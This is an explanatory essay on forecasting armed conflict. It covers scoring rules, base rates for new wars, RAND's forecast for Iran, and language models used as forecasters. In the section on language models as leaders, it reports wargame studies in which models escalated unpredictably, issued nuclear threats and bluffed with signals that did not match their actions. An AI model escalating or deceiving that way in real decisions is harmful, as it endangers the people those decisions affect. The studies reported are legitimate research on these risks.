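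The Economist cites CAST's forecast for the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023 as an example of its success. The forecast of two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings was exactly right. Even a perfect model would need some luck to get all three numbers right. If the true averages were 2 battles, 4 attacks on civilians and 0.1 bombings, and events occurred independently, all three counts would match about 5% of the time. CAST makes forecasts for provinces all over the world, so some exact matches are bound to occur. The average error is more informative, and ACLED publishes accuracy figures for earlier forecasts alongside the new ones. Its dashboard also shows each area's recent average, so users can check whether the model was more accurate than assuming violence would continue at its usual level.

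### Scoring a range of outcomes

A single number is a poor forecast for a war that may either end or escalate. The VIEWS Prediction Challenge of 2023/24, funded by the German foreign ministry, therefore asked researchers for a distribution, meaning a set of possible death tolls and the likelihood of each. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry, teams had to forecast monthly deaths in every country from July 2024 to June 2025 before they knew the outcomes. They also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023 as an interim test.

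The main measure in Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, is the continuous ranked probability score:

score = average distance from the forecast values to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two forecast values.

Lower scores are better. Suppose a war will either stop before next month, killing no one, or kill 200 people that month. A forecaster who predicts 100 deaths is wrong by 100 in both cases and scores 100. A forecaster who gives 0 and 200 equal chances is also wrong by 100 on average, but the score subtracts half the average difference between two values drawn at random from the forecast. That difference is 100, so the second forecaster scores 100 − 50 = 50, which is better because the forecast included both possible outcomes.

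One benchmark treats the death tolls of the past 12 months as 12 equally likely forecasts for each future month. Another always predicts zero, which is right in most countries in most months. These benchmarks are more demanding than the fixed pass marks of the ICEWS competition.

The entry based on Markov models divides countries' histories into states such as peace, escalation and continuing conflict. It estimates the chance of moving between states, simulates many paths and draws a death toll for each month that is typical of the country's state. In the interim test it beat the benchmarks and was among the best entries. But the researchers could already know what had happened in 2018 to 2023, so the live forecasts from July 2024 are a fairer test.

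Chadefaux's group entered a method that finds past sequences of monthly deaths shaped like a country's recent one and forecasts a repeat of what followed them. Both entries describe how violence usually develops, without modeling leaders who weigh offers or anticipate a rival's response.

The scoring also gives modellers little reason to concentrate on new wars. It measures error in number of deaths, so misjudging Ukraine's monthly toll by 1,000 counts as much as completely missing a new war that kills 1,000 people a month. A model could do well overall by forecasting a few large wars slightly better than its competitors.

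### Why new conflicts are harder to foresee

Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, told The Economist that past conflict is the best predictor of conflict. This makes sense because once a war has started, armed organisations have commanders, money and supply routes, and the commitment problems that prevented a settlement last year usually still exist. In a peaceful country, a forecaster has to predict whether such organisations will form at all.

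Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, considers only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where fighting is already under way. He finds them all unreliable for predicting new conflicts. He suggests that the data miss what sets off a crisis, since growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people see it.

New civil wars are rare, which would make them hard to forecast even with better data. Suppose 40 countries with a recent conflict each have a 70% chance of fighting next year, and 150 peaceful countries each have a 1% chance. Predicting war in all 40 gives about 70% precision without any model. Among the peaceful countries, about 15 wars will start in ten years. A good model that issues 15 warnings a year for these countries might catch ten of those wars, but 140 of its 150 warnings would be false alarms, giving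 a precision of about 7%.

A rule based only on whether a country had a recent conflict gets an AUC of 0.94 across all 190 countries in this example. That is about as high as the scores of Ward and colleagues' models, yet the rule assigns the same risk to every country without a recent conflict. An AUC for all countries together is therefore almost no guide to how well a model predicts new wars.

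The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the hard problem of conflict prediction. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), they used software to reduce about four million newspaper articles to a small number of topics, then gave the topics and each country's history of violence to a model made of decision trees. The trees mostly split the data by past violence first and then used the news to separate countries with similar histories, so the news was most useful where past violence was least informative. Some topics indicated lower risk, and these became more important for predicting outbreaks in peaceful countries.

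Warnings with low precision can still be worth acting on. A warning that is right 7% of the time would be a very poor reason for a military intervention, but it could justify a diplomatic mission. If the mission costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of preventing a war that would cost 200, its expected benefit is 0.07 × 0.20 × 200 = 2.8 units, almost three times its cost.

Gartzke's argument implies that war will remain partly unpredictable however much news a model is given, because it depends partly on what leaders hide. Commitment problems are more promising for forecasters, since the events that cause them are often public. In Sudan, for example, a December 2022 agreement was supposed to merge the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces into the army. The generals wanted this done within two years, and the paramilitaries wanted ten. War broke out between them in April 2023. Powell and Walter's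 work would lead us to expect trouble over such a merger, whereas a model that counts agreements might have treated this one as a step towards peace.

Sudan is an easy case to pick in hindsight, and it had already been far from peaceful. To learn how much such deadlines add to a forecast, researchers would need to list all of them in advance, including the many that pass without a war. They could then add the number of months until an armed group has to disarm as a variable in a statistical model. This may be the simplest way for bargaining theory to improve forecasts, and it doesn't require simulating the bargaining.

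### A 20% chance for Iran

Iran shows how quickly a list of dangerous countries can become outdated. It isn't among the ten countries in PRIO's forecast for 2026. In January its government violently suppressed mass protests, and in late February airstrikes by the United States and Israel began a war. VIEWS would count the war but not the suppression, because the protesters were unarmed.

In February, the US research organisation RAND completed an AI system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF). Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, calls it "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have wanted. In May, during a truce, The Economist asked RAND for an ISF forecast, and the system gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. ISF used no classified intelligence, and nobody at RAND vetted the inputs or the result, though they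 would for a government client.

The Economist's article doesn't explain how the system reaches its numbers or whether it represents strategic actors. RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have also published a method with the same name, in Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Whether the AI system automates this method isn't clear. The method itself has five steps and no simulated players:

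1. Planners agree with the policymakers on a topic and a period.
2. They write several scenarios, break each into driving forces and visible signals, and turn the signals into precise questions.
3. They arrange the questions on a map and rank them.
4. Forecasters give probabilities, which the planners use to revise the scenarios.
5. The planners brief the policymakers, and the cycle starts again.

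The planners choose questions by the value of information, meaning how much an answer would change the overall forecast. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of falling this year, and there is a 10% chance that an army unit will mutiny. If a mutiny would raise the risk to 70%, the absence of one should lower it to about 14%. A question that could move the forecast only between 19% and 21% would be much less useful. People forecasting a mutiny may well think about what the officers want and fear, so their judgement brings strategy into the forecast. The RAND programme that did this work has since closed. RAND's archive contains 298 scored questions and about 200,000 forecasts from 3,433 people.

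On 5 December 2026, Iran International's *Iran FM defends January crackdown, vows to repeat it if necessary* (2026) quoted Iran's foreign minister, who was still in office and still defending the regime's methods. If the 20% risk had been spread evenly from mid-May, about 2.5% would remain for the last 26 days of the year.

Scoring the forecast still requires a decision about what "replaced" means. Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader as a result of the February strikes, but Hafezi and McDowall reported in August that Iranians had neither seen nor heard him since (*Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war*, 2026). By November, six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026). Most people would say the Islamic Republic has survived, but someone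 who thinks of the regime as rule by a senior cleric could argue that it has already been replaced.

If the regime survives the year, the system's 20% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.04. The Economist thought 20% was higher than many experts would go, and an expert who said 5% would earn a better score of 0.0025. But traders on the betting site Polymarket had put the chance at 19% on 4 May, according to Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?*, so the system's forecast was almost the same as a number anyone could look up. One event can't show whether 20% was too high, and RAND would need to publish dozens of such forecasts before anyone could judge the system.

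### Language models as forecasters

A language model can read the same news as a human analyst and answer a question in seconds. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that makes forecasts in three stages. Several copies of a model search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising model then investigates their disagreements and reconciles them. Finally, a statistical correction moves the result away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. One common correction raises the odds to a power, such as 1.5, which changes a forecast of 20% to 11% and one of 80% to 89%.

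On ForecastBench, a public test of questions about future events, the system did as well as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. It did worse than the market price on a harder set of questions from betting markets, but averaging its forecasts with the price beat the price alone, so its forecasts contained information that the price didn't reflect. These results date from November 2025, and the language models available a year later are considerably stronger.

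ForecastBench covers many subjects, including economics and the weather. Its conflict questions use ACLED's data and ask, for example, whether a country will have more riots in a given month than its monthly average over the past year. A forecaster can answer many of these well by knowing that violence persists and that unusual peaks tend to subside. Equalling superforecasters on the whole test therefore doesn't show that a system can foresee a new insurgency. A better comparison would test language models, CAST and the recent average on the same provinces in the same weeks, with separate results for places that had been quiet.

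Language models are hard to test fairly on past events, because their training data may include the outcome and a search for old news can return an article written later. The ICEWS competition had a similar hindsight problem, but it is worse for language models because nobody can list everything in their training data. Live tests avoid the problem because the forecasts are made before the outcome is known.

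### Language models as leaders and factions

Researchers also use language models as agents in simulations. Bueno de Mesquita's stakeholders follow formulas, and StateSim's leaders follow hundreds of numerical settings. A language model instead gets a written description of its role, goals, resources and rivals, and replies with a choice and reasons for it.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a language model govern eight invented countries for two simulated weeks. Each day every country chose from a list of 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, even when the scenario began with no conflict.

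Newer models still escalate in such settings. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so a leader could bluff and its opponent could learn to distrust it. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* reports that 95% of the games included nuclear signalling and 76% included strategic nuclear threats.

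Real leaders have been through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, so these rates can't be treated as forecasts. The games began in acute crises, and losing one has no consequences for a language model. Agents that escalate too easily would produce many false alarms if used to forecast civil war.

The choice of language model also affects the results. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An analyst simulating a militia leader might get a war from one model and a ceasefire from another, given the same description. The setting Q in the expected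 utility model has a similar effect, but an analyst can see Q and vary it.

Comparing language models with people is a better test than comparing them with other models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 214 national security experts who played teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Those differences are a serious weakness for predicting whether a particular faction will attack.

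All of these experiments concern states, which have one government and a clear chain of command. A rebel movement may split, lose its fighters to a rival or run out of money. A simulation of an insurgency would have to include agents that face some of these problems, and perhaps use separate agents for commanders, fighters and villagers.

It would also have to be scored on events that aren't in the models' training data. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua and colleagues, 2023) simulated the First World War, among other conflicts, and compared the simulated alliances and declarations of war with the real ones. The countries' names were disguised, but a model trained on thousands of accounts of 1914 might still identify the situation. A fair test on civil conflict would start from the position of real factions after the model's training ended, record the simulated outcomes and later compare them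 with what happened. It would need many conflicts, and the obvious baseline would be a forecast that each faction keeps doing what it did last month.

In Green's experiments, students who role-played a conflict correctly predicted its outcome twice as often as game theorists did, but each forecast needed about six people. One good reason to try language models is that they could run the same role-play thousands of times at little cost. As with Lustick's simulations, however, every run would share the model's own errors, such as exaggerating how often insulted leaders attack.

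### What would happen if...?

Defenders of strategic models often say that forecasting is the wrong test, because the models are meant to show what would happen if a government acted differently. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the US think tank SCSP, proposes an integrated AI simulation platform, to be built after several years of work on separate models. Analysts would treat the earlier models' outputs as data points to compare with one another.

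Statistics can answer a "what if" question when a policy has already varied enough between places or periods for researchers to isolate its effect. Berman and colleagues, for example, estimated how small reconstruction projects affected violence in Iraq by comparing changes within districts.

The case for strategic models is strongest where people respond to a policy by changing their plans. Suppose rebels can make 12 attacks a month and divide them equally between two towns. The army puts a garrison in one town, and the rebels then attack it twice a month and the other town ten times. They have moved four attacks to the easier target, and the garrison has prevented none. A researcher who compares the towns would conclude that a garrison prevents eight attacks a month, so a second one should reduce the total from 12 to four. But with both towns guarded, the rebels might go back to six attacks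 on each.

Choosing the garrisoned town by lottery wouldn't remove the error, because the second town is affected too. König and colleagues' simulated arms embargoes failed for a similar reason. When some groups fought less, others fought more. A modeller who thinks about the rebels' options would at least look for this effect, but couldn't use the model to establish how large it is. Some rebels might give up when both towns have garrisons, and others might start attacking the road between them.

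Governments could test such predictions by introducing a policy in some whole regions before others, choosing the order by lottery and asking each modeller beforehand how large the effect will be. Regions are large enough to contain most of the displaced attacks, but there are few of them, which makes small effects hard to detect. If changes in half-yearly attacks varied between districts by about 60 per 100,000 residents for reasons unrelated to the policy, even a trial that divided Iraq's 104 districts equally could reliably detect only effects of about 33 or more, which is over half the average level of violence that Berman and colleagues recorded. Modellers would have to predict the results of many programmes, in several countries, before their records were informative.

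They would also need a simple baseline, as forecasters of violence do. The obvious choice is to predict that a policy will have no effect. That prediction would be hard to beat, since about 90% of the reconstruction money in Iraq had no detectable effect on violence. A contest like ICEWS that tested predictions of policy effects would show whether StateSim's detailed simulations of leaders are worth the added effort.

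A quicker check is to test a model's other implications. In the example of the two towns, attacks on the unguarded one should increase soon after the first garrison arrives. If they don't, the army learns that the model is wrong before paying for a second garrison. Berman and colleagues ran a similar test when they checked whether small projects worked better than large ones, as their theory predicted.

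Strategy also affects forecasts once people use them. Scognamillo warns that a prediction of unrest may tempt a government to crack down before anything has happened. The crackdown can prevent the unrest, which makes a correct forecast look wrong, or enrage people enough to cause unrest that would not otherwise have occurred. Rebels can respond to forecasts too. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are making social media less useful for prediction. Statistical models are trained on years when few people had a reason to manipulate the data, and their accuracy may fall when more people do.

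Forecasters already have to consider whether publishing a forecast could harm the people it describes. In April 2026 the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, forecast that conflict, drought and flooding would displace 304,362 Somalis over the following three months. It withheld some of the geographical detail because a precise map could have drawn unwelcome attention to the people most at risk.
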